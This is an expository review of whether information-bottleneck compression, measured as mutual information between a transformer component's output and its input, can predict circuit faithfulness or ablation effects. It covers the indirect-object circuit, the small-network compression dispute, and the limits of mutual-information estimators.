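# Measuring information-bottleneck compression in transformer components, and what it says about circuit faithfulness

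## Components, mutual information, compression and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network by analysing its internal computation. Much of this research involves identifying which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. The standard test is an intervention in which a researcher replaces one part's output with something uninformative and observes how the model's answer changes. Exact testing requires a separate run of the model for each part, and a large language model has many parts.

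Information theory offers another kind of measure, which is how much someone could infer about the model's input text from the output of one component. Researchers can measure this from recordings alone, without intervening on the model. If the output reveals little about the text, the component has discarded most of its input. Some researchers treat this compression as a sign of what the component does. They reason that a component that discards nearly everything except the answer is probably the one supplying it. This reasoning depends on several terms that different papers use in different ways.

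### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the model uses the resulting vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately.

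Circuit researchers mostly picture this machinery as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it. Every position has a residual stream, a vector that starts out as the token's embedding. A component reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds its result back. The stream after layer ℓ is therefore a plain sum:

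h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, Attn_k is the total output of the heads in layer k, and MLP_k is the output of that layer's MLP. A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative.

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate the term that one head adds and record or replace it. That term is the head's activation, T. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head usually works in only 64 or 128. Having fewer dimensions doesn't limit how much information the head can carry, since even one real number, with enough decimals, can encode a whole prompt.

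### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable X in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Suppose a model receives only four prompts, all equally often. The right next word is "Mary" in two of them and "John" in the other two, and each name occurs once with a store and once with a park. If X is the prompt, identifying it takes two yes-or-no questions, so H(X) is 2 bits. The right next word, Y, is one of two equally likely names, so H(Y) is 1 bit.

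Now imagine a head that outputs one vector whenever the answer is Mary and another whenever it is John, wherever the scene takes place. Someone who sees the vector can narrow four prompts down to two, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

The general formula is I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) / (p(x)p(t))], which is zero exactly when X and T are independent. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. The same formula with Y in place of X gives the target information I(T;Y), here also 1 bit. Other imaginary heads come out differently:

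| What the head writes | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | I(T;Y) / I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right name | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The right name and the place | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The place only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The right name, but the wrong one a quarter of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| The same vector every time | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The head that writes the name and the head that writes the place have the same mutual information with the input, I(X;T), but only one of them is useful for the task. Interpreting a component's low I(X;T) therefore also requires its I(T;Y).

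*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) bases its analysis of neural networks on two properties of mutual information. The first is the data-processing inequality. If T₂ depends on X only through T₁, then I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁), so processing can lose information about the input but cannot create any. In a simple network, where each layer sees only the layer before it, this gives a descending chain, H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …, and a similar chain holds for information about the target.

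In a transformer, the chain holds for the whole residual stream, with all positions taken together, but not for single components or single positions. A head in the ninth layer can carry more information about the input than a head in the fifth, because it reads a stream that still contains the original embeddings and its input does not have to pass through the earlier head. The stream at the last word of a prompt starts with no information about the earlier words and gains it as heads bring it in. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, adds that estimates of mutual information can violate the inequality even in networks where the true values obey it.

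Mutual information is also invariant under any reversible change to T, such as a rotation or a rescaling, so the number of bits doesn't reliably show how important a component is. If a head's output shrank a thousandfold, its mutual information with the prompt would stay the same, but its term in the sum would be so small that it would have little effect on later components.

The table does not show a difficulty with real heads. They are deterministic and almost never output exactly the same vector for two different prompts, so the true I(X;T) is usually just the logarithm of the number of prompts in the dataset or, as Geiger explains, infinite when the input is continuous.

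### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of relevant information. Their example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps all the words, so a listener who cares only about words can discard nearly everything else. One who wants to know who is speaking has to keep something different. Relevance therefore depends on a second variable, Y, which the researcher has to choose. The method looks for a representation T of X that minimises

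I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The number β sets how much weight information about Y gets relative to compression. At β = 0 only compression counts, and the best T maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the best T keeps more of the information in X that is relevant to Y. T can never contain more information about Y than X does (I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)).

With β = 2, the imaginary head that writes only the name scores 1 − 2 = −1, while the head that writes name and place and the head that always writes the same vector both score 0. The first head is best because it has the lowest score. With β = 0.5, the name scores 0.5 and the constant vector still scores 0, so it is best to write nothing about the input. The best choice changes at β = 1 because, in this example, each bit about the answer requires exactly one bit about the input. When the input leaves the answer partly uncertain, later bits about the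 answer require more bits about the input than earlier ones, and each value of β then gives a different point on the curve of best trade-offs.

Some papers attach β to I(X;T) instead of I(T;Y). Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, maximise I(T;Y) − βI(X;T). They warn in a footnote that a large β in their notation means strong compression, whereas in the older convention it favours keeping information about Y. Their β is one divided by the β of Tishby and colleagues. On handwritten digits, their lowest error was 1.13%, at β = 0.001, which is 1,000 in the original form. The error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where T kept less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is too little to tell ten digits apart.

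*Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) lists the variants paper by paper. One of them, the conditional entropy bottleneck, replaces I(X;T) with I(X;T|Y), the information T carries about the input once the answer is known. When T depends on Y only through X, this equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y). It is 0 for the head that writes only the name and 1 bit for the head that also writes the place, so it penalizes only irrelevant detail.

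### Four meanings of "compression"

The plainest meaning of compression is a low I(X;T) in the finished model, and the word should mean that unless otherwise specified. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used it to describe a process. They followed the layers of small networks through training and reported a short phase in which the layers gain information about the labels, then a much longer one in which I(X;T) falls. A layer can lose a good deal of information about the input and still end up with more than a layer that never had much.

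A third meaning is efficiency. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measure it with the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call optimality. The ratio approaches 1 when a representation keeps only what helps to predict the output. They average over the layers of a whole language model and deliberately do not study single heads. The ratio also doesn't measure how much information a representation carries. In the table above, the head that gets the name wrong a quarter of the time scores 1, the same as the reliable head, although it carries only about a fifth as much information.

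"Compressed" can also mean that only a few of a model's components take part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes circuits as sparse subgraphs of a model's components. This sparsity shortens the description of the model. It is measured in components rather than in bits, the unit for the other three meanings, and each component in a very small subgraph may still pass on all the information it reads.

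Geometric compression, in which activations sit in tight clusters, one for each class, is different from lower mutual information. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) built a toy model in which they could vary the spread of the clusters and the amount of added noise separately. Either tight clusters or strong noise gave low mutual information, but only tight clusters affected the geometric measure. In about 500 trained networks, the relation between geometric compression and mutual information was nonlinear, and it changed sign under some training settings. A plot showing tight clusters is therefore weak evidence about the amount of mutual information.

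### Circuits and the indirect-object task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to one behaviour. Its nodes are components, or finer units within them, and its edges are the flows of information between them. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary", and the plausible wrong answer is the subject, "John".

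They scored each answer by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

Their circuit has 26 heads and carries out a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the last position, where it steers attention away from John. Finally, the "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. It contains 18% of the model's 144 heads, so how sparse a circuit looks depends a good deal on whether one counts heads or pairs.

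Finding such heads takes ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with a value that lacks the relevant information. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, probably because later components rely on the average value of their inputs. They instead used the average activation over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurred but preserves the fact that a name occurred. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved too much information, because they all repeat a name and the repetition is a clue.

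In patching, the replacement is the component's activation on another specific input. Path patching narrows this down to chosen routes through the model, which separates the direct effect of a head on the output from its effect by way of other heads. Barez and colleagues write the effect of all these interventions in the same form:

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with the activations of S replaced)

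S is the component or set of components, and M is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. The effect can be negative. For example, GPT-2 small has "negative name movers", attention heads that lower the correct name's logit, so removing their contribution raises the logit difference.

An ablation effect also needs a comparison, since removing any part of a network tends to do some damage. Li and Subramani compare circuits with random sets of components of the same size and type, on six tasks (including the indirect-object task) in five newer models. Ablating a circuit of heads and MLPs usually hurt more than ablating the random set. But with one of their two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks (5.4 points with the other method). A large ablation effect can thus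 mean that a component matters for nearly everything the model does, rather than for the task in particular.

To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how closely the model still behaves as before. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) is the average for the full model. For the indirect-object circuit, the gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. This score depends partly on the values that replace the ablated activations.

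Faithfulness alone does not determine which components belong in a circuit. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one works. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful but is only half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore added completeness, which requires that removing any set K of heads from the circuit affect it much as removing K affects the full model, so that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| stays small. Their circuit passed when they chose K at random or by type of head, but failed when they searched for the worst case, where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also required minimality, which means that for every head in the circuit there must be some set K such that removing the head after removing K makes a real difference. Every head passed, though for some the difference was as small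 as about 1% of the original score.

A smaller circuit, without the negative name movers and some backup heads described below, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It was more faithful than the larger circuit but more obviously incomplete. Later work also uses these terms differently, so scores with the same name can measure different things. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of a behaviour that the identified components explain, and they report that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

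When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over the copying. With this kind of redundancy, a head's "causal role" might mean either its membership in the circuit or the effect of ablating it. A name mover does the copying in the intact model, yet removing it may have little effect. A backup head belongs to the circuit but does almost nothing until other heads fail. A measure that predicts ablation effects well could therefore predict circuit membership badly, or the other way round.

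There is some reason to expect compression to track a component's ablation effect or its membership in a faithful circuit. A name mover head copies a name and drops the rest of the sentence, roughly as the first head in the table does. But a head's output can contain the answer without any later component using it, and several heads can contain the same answer. Barez and colleagues caution that information measures do not directly establish causal mechanisms. Only experiments can settle two remaining questions. The first is whether I(X;T) can be measured for a single component of a trained transformer, from a finite sample of prompts and in 64 or more dimensions, so that the estimate reflects the component and not the estimation method. The second is whether that estimate predicts the component's ablation effect or circuit membership.

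## The dispute over compression in small networks

The first long argument about measuring I(X;T) in trained networks concerned networks with fewer than 50 neurons. Several groups trained almost the same network on the same data and disagreed about whether its layers compress. I(X;T) is infinite or constant in most networks of this kind, and much of the disagreement came from how each group obtained a finite, changing value for it.

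### The original experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a synthetic task with 4,096 equally likely inputs, each a string of 12 binary digits representing 12 points on a sphere. A rule unaffected by rotations of the sphere gave each input a label of 0 or 1. They made the rule slightly random, so that the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label. The network's layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, and the hidden neurons applied tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

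To compute mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's activation with its bin number. They counted the combinations of bins that occurred across all 4,096 inputs. They did this throughout training for 50 networks with different random starting weights and plotted each layer as a point on the "information plane", with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other.

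The fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), and the compression phase took up the remaining thousands. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall in I(X;T) to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the adjustments varied more from batch to batch than they moved the weights in any consistent direction. The weights then wandered almost at random while the training error stayed low. In their view, this wandering makes layers lose detail that the labels don't require, and losing it is largely why deep networks avoid overfitting (doing well on the training examples but badly on new ones).

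Some of their results limit this conclusion. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they checked only that the weight adjustments became noisy and did not estimate mutual information. They treated each layer as a single variable and suspected that interpreting single neurons could be meaningless, because many different sets of weights ended up at nearly the same point on the plane. Applying the measure to single components therefore uses it in a way they doubted.

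### Replacing tanh

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced the two phases in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so they set 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations in training. I(X;T) now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

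They found the same difference in a larger network trained on MNIST (784-1024-20-20-20-10), using a kernel density estimator, which assumes Gaussian noise around each activation and computes how much the resulting distributions overlap. The tanh layers compressed, but the ReLU layers did not. The ReLU network's final classification layer did compress, but its neurons were sigmoidal, so their outputs were bounded at both ends.

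A model with a single hidden neuron shows how the activation function affects binned estimates of the mutual information between input and output. The input X comes from a normal distribution, and the neuron multiplies it by a weight w and applies tanh. When w is near zero, all the outputs are near zero and share a few bins, so the estimate is low. As w grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When w is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1 and lands in one of the two outermost bins, so the estimate falls to about 1 bit. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a tanh neuron passes through all these stages. With ReLU, half the inputs give exactly zero and the rest spread over more bins as w grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

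The fall also depended on the bins. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the original tanh network's bins evenly along each neuron's input instead of its output, making them narrower near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's number format allows, most layers stayed at 12 bits for nearly all of training.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. Their tanh networks compressed about as much as before when trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. Weight adjustments also became noisy in ReLU networks that never compressed. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted while it compressed. Two linear networks (networks that only multiply and add) did not compress, and one generalised well while the other overfitted badly.

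One of their experiments partly supports the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered to the task and 70 that did not. Total information about the input did not fall, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew and then shrank, while the network was still learning the relevant ones. A component could therefore discard task-irrelevant information without any drop in its total I(X;T).

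The defenders replied on OpenReview, a public peer-review website, while the first version was still under review, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote, "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly," and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded by adding the kernel estimator and another based on distances between neighbouring activations, and still found no compression in ReLU layers. Noshad and colleagues then built a new estimator, EDGE, tried it on the defenders' ReLU example and saw both phases. But Geiger points out that EDGE also begins by binning, which treats nearby activations as the same, so the fall in estimated mutual information could come from activations moving closer together. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022),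 includes a version of the original paper that still describes a fast fitting phase and a slow compression phase in each layer.

### Why the exact value is infinite or constant

Better estimates could not have settled this exchange, because the exact I(X;T) behaves as neither side reported. In the first case, the input is continuous, such as a number X drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a neuron outputs T = tanh(X).

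1. Divide the range of T into bins. The network adds no randomness, so X determines the bin exactly, and H(bin(T)|X) = 0. The information that the bin carries about X is therefore its whole entropy, H(bin(T)).
2. Cut every bin in half. Once the bins are narrow, an output is about equally likely to fall in either half, so learning which half takes one more yes-or-no question. The entropy grows by about 1 bit.
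3. Repeat. Each halving adds about another bit, and since T is a real number with unlimited decimals, the halving never has to stop. I(X;T) is the limit of this process, which is infinite.

A layer that contains this neuron carries at least as much information as the neuron alone, so its I(X;T) is infinite too. Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove a general version in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. If the input has a continuous part and the activation function is tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU (a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero), I(X;T) is infinite in every layer for almost every choice of weights. With ordinary ReLU, I(X;T) can be finite, because the function maps whole ranges of inputs to exactly zero, so a layer may have only finitely many different outputs.

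Now suppose that the input can take only N distinct values, all equally likely, as in the original experiment. With randomly chosen weights and a function like tanh, the chance that two different inputs produce exactly the same activation is zero. Someone who sees T can then work out X with certainty. This means that H(X|T) = 0, and

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = log₂ N

For 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;T) is 12 bits in every layer, before, during and after training. Binning gives the same value once the bins are fine enough to put every input in its own cell. By the same reasoning, nearly every attention head has an I(X;T) of 9.97 bits on 1,000 equally likely prompts, whether it moves names or does nothing useful.

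Coarse bins lower the estimate because different inputs share cells, and the number of cells depends on the layer's width. A layer of two neurons with 30 bins each has 900 cells, so its estimate can't exceed 9.8 bits, even if the exact activations identify all 4,096 inputs. This may explain part of the orderly decline from layer to layer in the original plots, since those layers also get narrower. Geiger describes a test by Schiemer and Ye with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons. The estimate for the third layer stayed below the estimate for the fourth throughout training, although the fourth layer gets all its information about the input from the third.

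These facts also make it hard to train a network by minimising I(X;T) − βI(T;Y). Amjad and Geiger show that for a network without randomness the objective is usually either infinite or piecewise constant. In the piecewise constant case, small changes to the weights leave the objective unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Even when mutual information is finite, it doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract, which matters for circuits. Amjad and Geiger compare two networks with the same I(X;T) and perfect information about the class. In one, a single threshold on the output separates the classes, while the other needs a more complicated rule. An attention head could likewise have a high I(T;Y) but write the answer in a form that later components can't use.

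### Noise and scale

Adding random noise to the activation makes I(X;T) finite, because the noise hides the later decimals. Kernel density estimators do this on paper, after the network has run. The cost is that the result depends on how large the activation is compared with the noise. If the activation has a normal distribution with variance s² and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², then

I = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

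Saxe and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a network of two weights, which computes w₂w₁X. Its hidden activation is w₁X. If the activation and the noise start with equal variance, then s²/σ² = 1 and I = ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the network generalises equally well. But the activation becomes 10 times as large and its variance 100 times as large, so I rises to ½ log₂ 101 = 3.33 bits. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 would instead give 0.007 bits, so the same function can look strongly compressed or hardly compressed.

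An attention head can be rescaled in the same way. The head computes a short vector, then multiplies it by an output matrix to get the term that it adds to the residual stream. Making the short vector 10 times larger and the output matrix 10 times smaller leaves that term unchanged, but it raises the information estimated for the short vector if the added noise has a fixed size. Measuring the added term instead avoids this problem, though the estimate would still tend to be higher for heads that write large vectors.

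Rescaling every activation to a standard size removes this bias, but it brings back the drawback of exact mutual information, which does not reflect a head's output size. Choosing a noise level means assuming which differences between activations count. That assumption could be sensible if later components could not distinguish activations closer together than the noise level. Saxe and colleagues object that the networks in the original experiment contain no such noise, and that nobody had shown that robustness to it affects how well a network generalises.

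### Noise inside the network

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues answered part of this objection by building the noise into the network. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron and passed the noisy values on, during both training and testing. The network itself then loses fine detail, and I(X;T) is finite and can change. Small amounts of noise did little harm. A convolutional network (a type designed for images) misclassified about 50 MNIST images both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. It made 51 errors at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

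They also traced what makes I(X;T) fall, starting with a single noisy tanh neuron that had to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. At first all four inputs gave the same output. As the weight grew, the outputs moved apart and I(X;T) rose. Then the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 converged near −1, and I(X;T) fell each time two of them became too close to distinguish through the noise. The compression was the clustering of inputs with the same label. With more noise, the three outputs were never distinguishable, and I(X;T) only rose. Whether the curve showed compression therefore depended on the noise level, even for one neuron learning one task.

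The same happened in the original 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 network. With tanh and noise of 0.005, the information in the fifth layer grew early in training and began to drop around epoch 80, when the activations started to cluster. With noise of 0.01, the neurons still clustered, but the information fell only slightly. Goldfeld and colleagues then retrained the network at the lower noise level with a constraint that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped most neurons from reaching the limits of tanh. The clusters and almost all of the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98%, against 97% for the network that compressed, whose error on new data also began to rise around epoch 3,200. Compression was therefore not necessary for good generalisation here. These experiments measured how well the whole network generalised, and did not test what its individual components do.

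The results modify the account by Saxe and colleagues of the activation function's role. A linear version of the network and a tiny leaky-ReLU network both compressed, although neither has a bounded activation function. Clustering was the common cause of compression, and tanh is one way to produce clustering. The ReLU version showed almost no compression, because some activations gathered at zero while others kept moving further apart.

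Their estimator treats a layer's noisy activations as a mixture of Gaussian clouds with known centres and computes the entropy of the mixture. Its accuracy is proven, but guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats in their main experiment would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more did not change the result. None of the hidden layers in that experiment had more than 10 neurons, and the required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer, so the guarantee would be useless in practice for a head with 64 dimensions.

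Goldfeld and colleagues also returned to networks without noise and argued that binned mutual information is best read as a measure of clustering, high when activations are spread over many cells and low when they gather in a few. In wide layers, it fails even at this. When they divided each neuron's range in their MNIST network into just two bins, the mutual information for every layer stayed close to ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, throughout training, because almost every one of the 10,000 images had its own cell. When they measured single neurons in the third layer instead, most showed a slow decline, a sign of clustering that the whole-layer measure did not detect. An attention head with 64 dimensions has 2⁶⁴ cells even with two bins per dimension, so a sample of prompts will often give the same uninformative result as the whole-layer measure.

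### Tasks with only one right answer

Another objection would remain even with perfect measurements of mutual information. In many tasks the input fully determines the answer, as a prompt in the indirect-object task determines the right name. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that in such tasks, at the best trade-offs between I(X;T) and I(T;Y), each bit about the input adds a full bit about the answer until T contains the whole answer, at H(Y) bits. Further information about the input adds nothing about the answer.

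As in the earlier example with imaginary heads, the best choice therefore changes only at β = 1. Every larger finite β selects the same solution, a copy of the answer, so varying β doesn't produce a range of increasingly detailed representations. Many of the optimal solutions are also uninteresting. Suppose the answer is one of two equally likely names, and T gives the right name for a random half of the prompts and a blank for the rest. Then I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are both 0.5 bits. This is the highest I(T;Y) possible at that level of compression, but T isn't a useful summary of the prompt. We therefore learn little about how a component works from knowing that it is optimal by this standard.

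The theory had also suggested that successive layers trade prediction for compression. In an accurate network they can barely do so, because the output has nearly all the information about the answer. Each earlier layer in a simple chain must have that information too, so the layers can differ only in how much other information they keep. The original experiment avoided the strict version of this problem because its labels were slightly random. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the difficulties still hold approximately when the input almost determines the answer.

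### Exact measurements and later revisions

By 2020, Geiger had compared the replications in a table of 20 entries, of which six report compression, five report none and nine are mixed. Even studies that trained neural networks to estimate the information disagreed. One found compression in deep layers from the first epoch, another found it late in training and mostly in early layers, and a third found none unless the training method penalised large weights. Chelombiev and colleagues, who adjusted their bins to the activations at every epoch, saw the estimate rise then fall, fall then rise, only rise or stay flat, depending on the random starting weights. Geiger concludes that results from different estimators don't really contradict each other, because the estimators measure different things under the same name. Shwartz-Ziv himself, working with Alemi, found no compression phase in infinitely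 wide networks in which the information is finite.

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to choose bins by training the original network with 8-bit activations, which limited each neuron to at most 256 values. Because the activations were discrete, they could calculate the mutual information exactly for the 4,096 inputs. All layers showed a fitting phase, and the output layer compressed. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. The compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported can therefore occur, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it is not general. Larger networks with many neurons per layer lost no information even at this low precision, which suggests that the limited precision of real hardware may not make I(X;T) informative in a transformer.

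Networks with binary activations allow another exact test. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) sets out conditions under which information-plane analysis is reliable, and concludes that many earlier analyses are unreliable even about whether a compression phase exists. In its toy examples, compression did not necessarily go with better generalisation.

Other recent work tries to preserve the two-phase account. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result by Gabrié and colleagues that ReLU networks can compress if the task includes irrelevant information. But their calculation assumed a small amount of added noise, and Geiger notes that the compression did not coincide with improvements in generalisation. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) changes the theory and finds clear compression phases in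 many settings where the standard version shows none. The new quantity may prove useful, but a fall in it is not evidence of a fall in I(X;T). *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) accepts the two phases and compares their timing with that of other delayed changes in training, such as grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Conklin and colleagues report the two phases in large language models, using another estimator.

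## Testing estimators on data whose mutual information is known

The groups that disagreed about small networks had no agreed true value to check their estimates against. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing data with a known, finite mutual information and comparing each estimate with it. These tests show how large an estimator's error might be once someone has chosen the noise or rounding that makes a deterministic head's information about its input finite, but they don't determine which noise or rounding to use.

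### How the estimators work

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced bins with distances between data points. For each pair (x, t) in a sample of N pairs, their estimator finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, where two pairs are close only if both their x values and their t values are close. It then counts the points that lie within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in t alone (n_t). If the variables are strongly related, points that are close in x are mostly close in t as well, so both counts stay small. The estimate in nats is

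I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_t + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. This is a point estimate, which can be too high or too low. It needs no training and little data when there are few dimensions. With many dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours tend to be far away.

MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network called a critic. The critic gives a score f(x,t) to each pair, and training pushes up the scores of real pairs and pushes down those of shuffled pairs, in which t comes from a different input. For any critic,

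I(X;T) ≥ average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

This is a variational lower bound, and the best possible critic makes the two sides equal. The bound is guaranteed only for exact averages. A few rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the last term, and if the sample misses them, the estimate comes out too high. In practice, MINE therefore gives a point estimate rather than a guaranteed lower bound. A variant called SMILE limits the scores in that term, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

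InfoNCE turns the problem into a matching task. From a batch of K real pairs, the critic has to pick out the t that belongs to each x. The estimate is the average over the batch of

ln [ e^f(x_i,t_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j e^f(x_i,t_j)) ]

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed ln K. With a batch of 128, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, however much information the variables share. On average over fresh data, InfoNCE is a lower bound on the mutual information, but if the critic has memorised its training pairs, the estimate on those pairs can exceed the true value.

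Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a bound from the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. Suppose the classifier guesses Y from T with error rate e, and there are M possible answers. Then

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1), with h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With two equally likely names, the bound reduces to 1 − h(e). An accuracy of 75% guarantees at least 0.19 bits, the value for the imaginary head that writes the wrong name a quarter of the time. Accuracies of 90% and 99% guarantee at least 0.53 and 0.92 bits. A more accurate classifier can only raise the bound.

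MINE, InfoNCE and Fano's inequality all give lower bounds on the mutual information I(X;T). A claim that a head compresses its input needs an upper bound, because a low lower bound is compatible with any larger true value. A researcher can get an upper bound by adding noise with a known distribution to the activations. For each prompt, the researcher then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the distribution of noisy activations and a fixed reference distribution. The average divergence is at least I(X;T), but it may be much larger if the reference fits the activations badly.

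### What a finite sample can guarantee

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered procedures that estimate a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. They proved that if a procedure's bound very probably holds whatever distribution the samples came from, that bound cannot be much larger than the order of ln N.

The argument is simplest for the KL divergence of a distribution p from another distribution q, of which mutual information is a special case. Even if this divergence is enormous, replacing q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise reduces it to at most ln N. But there is at least a one in four chance that N draws from the mixture include none from p, and such a sample is indistinguishable from a sample from q. The procedure can't tell the two cases apart, so its result has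 to stay below ln N in both.

For 10,000 samples, ln N is about 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits. This limit applies when the researcher already knows the joint distribution and samples only the unrelated pairs. When the researcher has only samples of real pairs, the theorem for mutual information gives a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5, which is 23.4 nats, or 33.8 bits. Both limits grow very slowly with the number of samples. Even under the looser one, guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

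An estimator can be accurate beyond this limit, but not with a guarantee that holds for all distributions. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on 128-dimensional normal data, using batches of 128 and settings tuned using the true mutual information. When the true value was 18.4 nats, InfoNCE gave 4.8 and MINE 9.4. When it was 106.3 nats, InfoNCE gave 4.85, its ceiling, and MINE 34.6. Raising InfoNCE's ceiling to 106 nats would take a batch of about 10⁴⁶ pairs.

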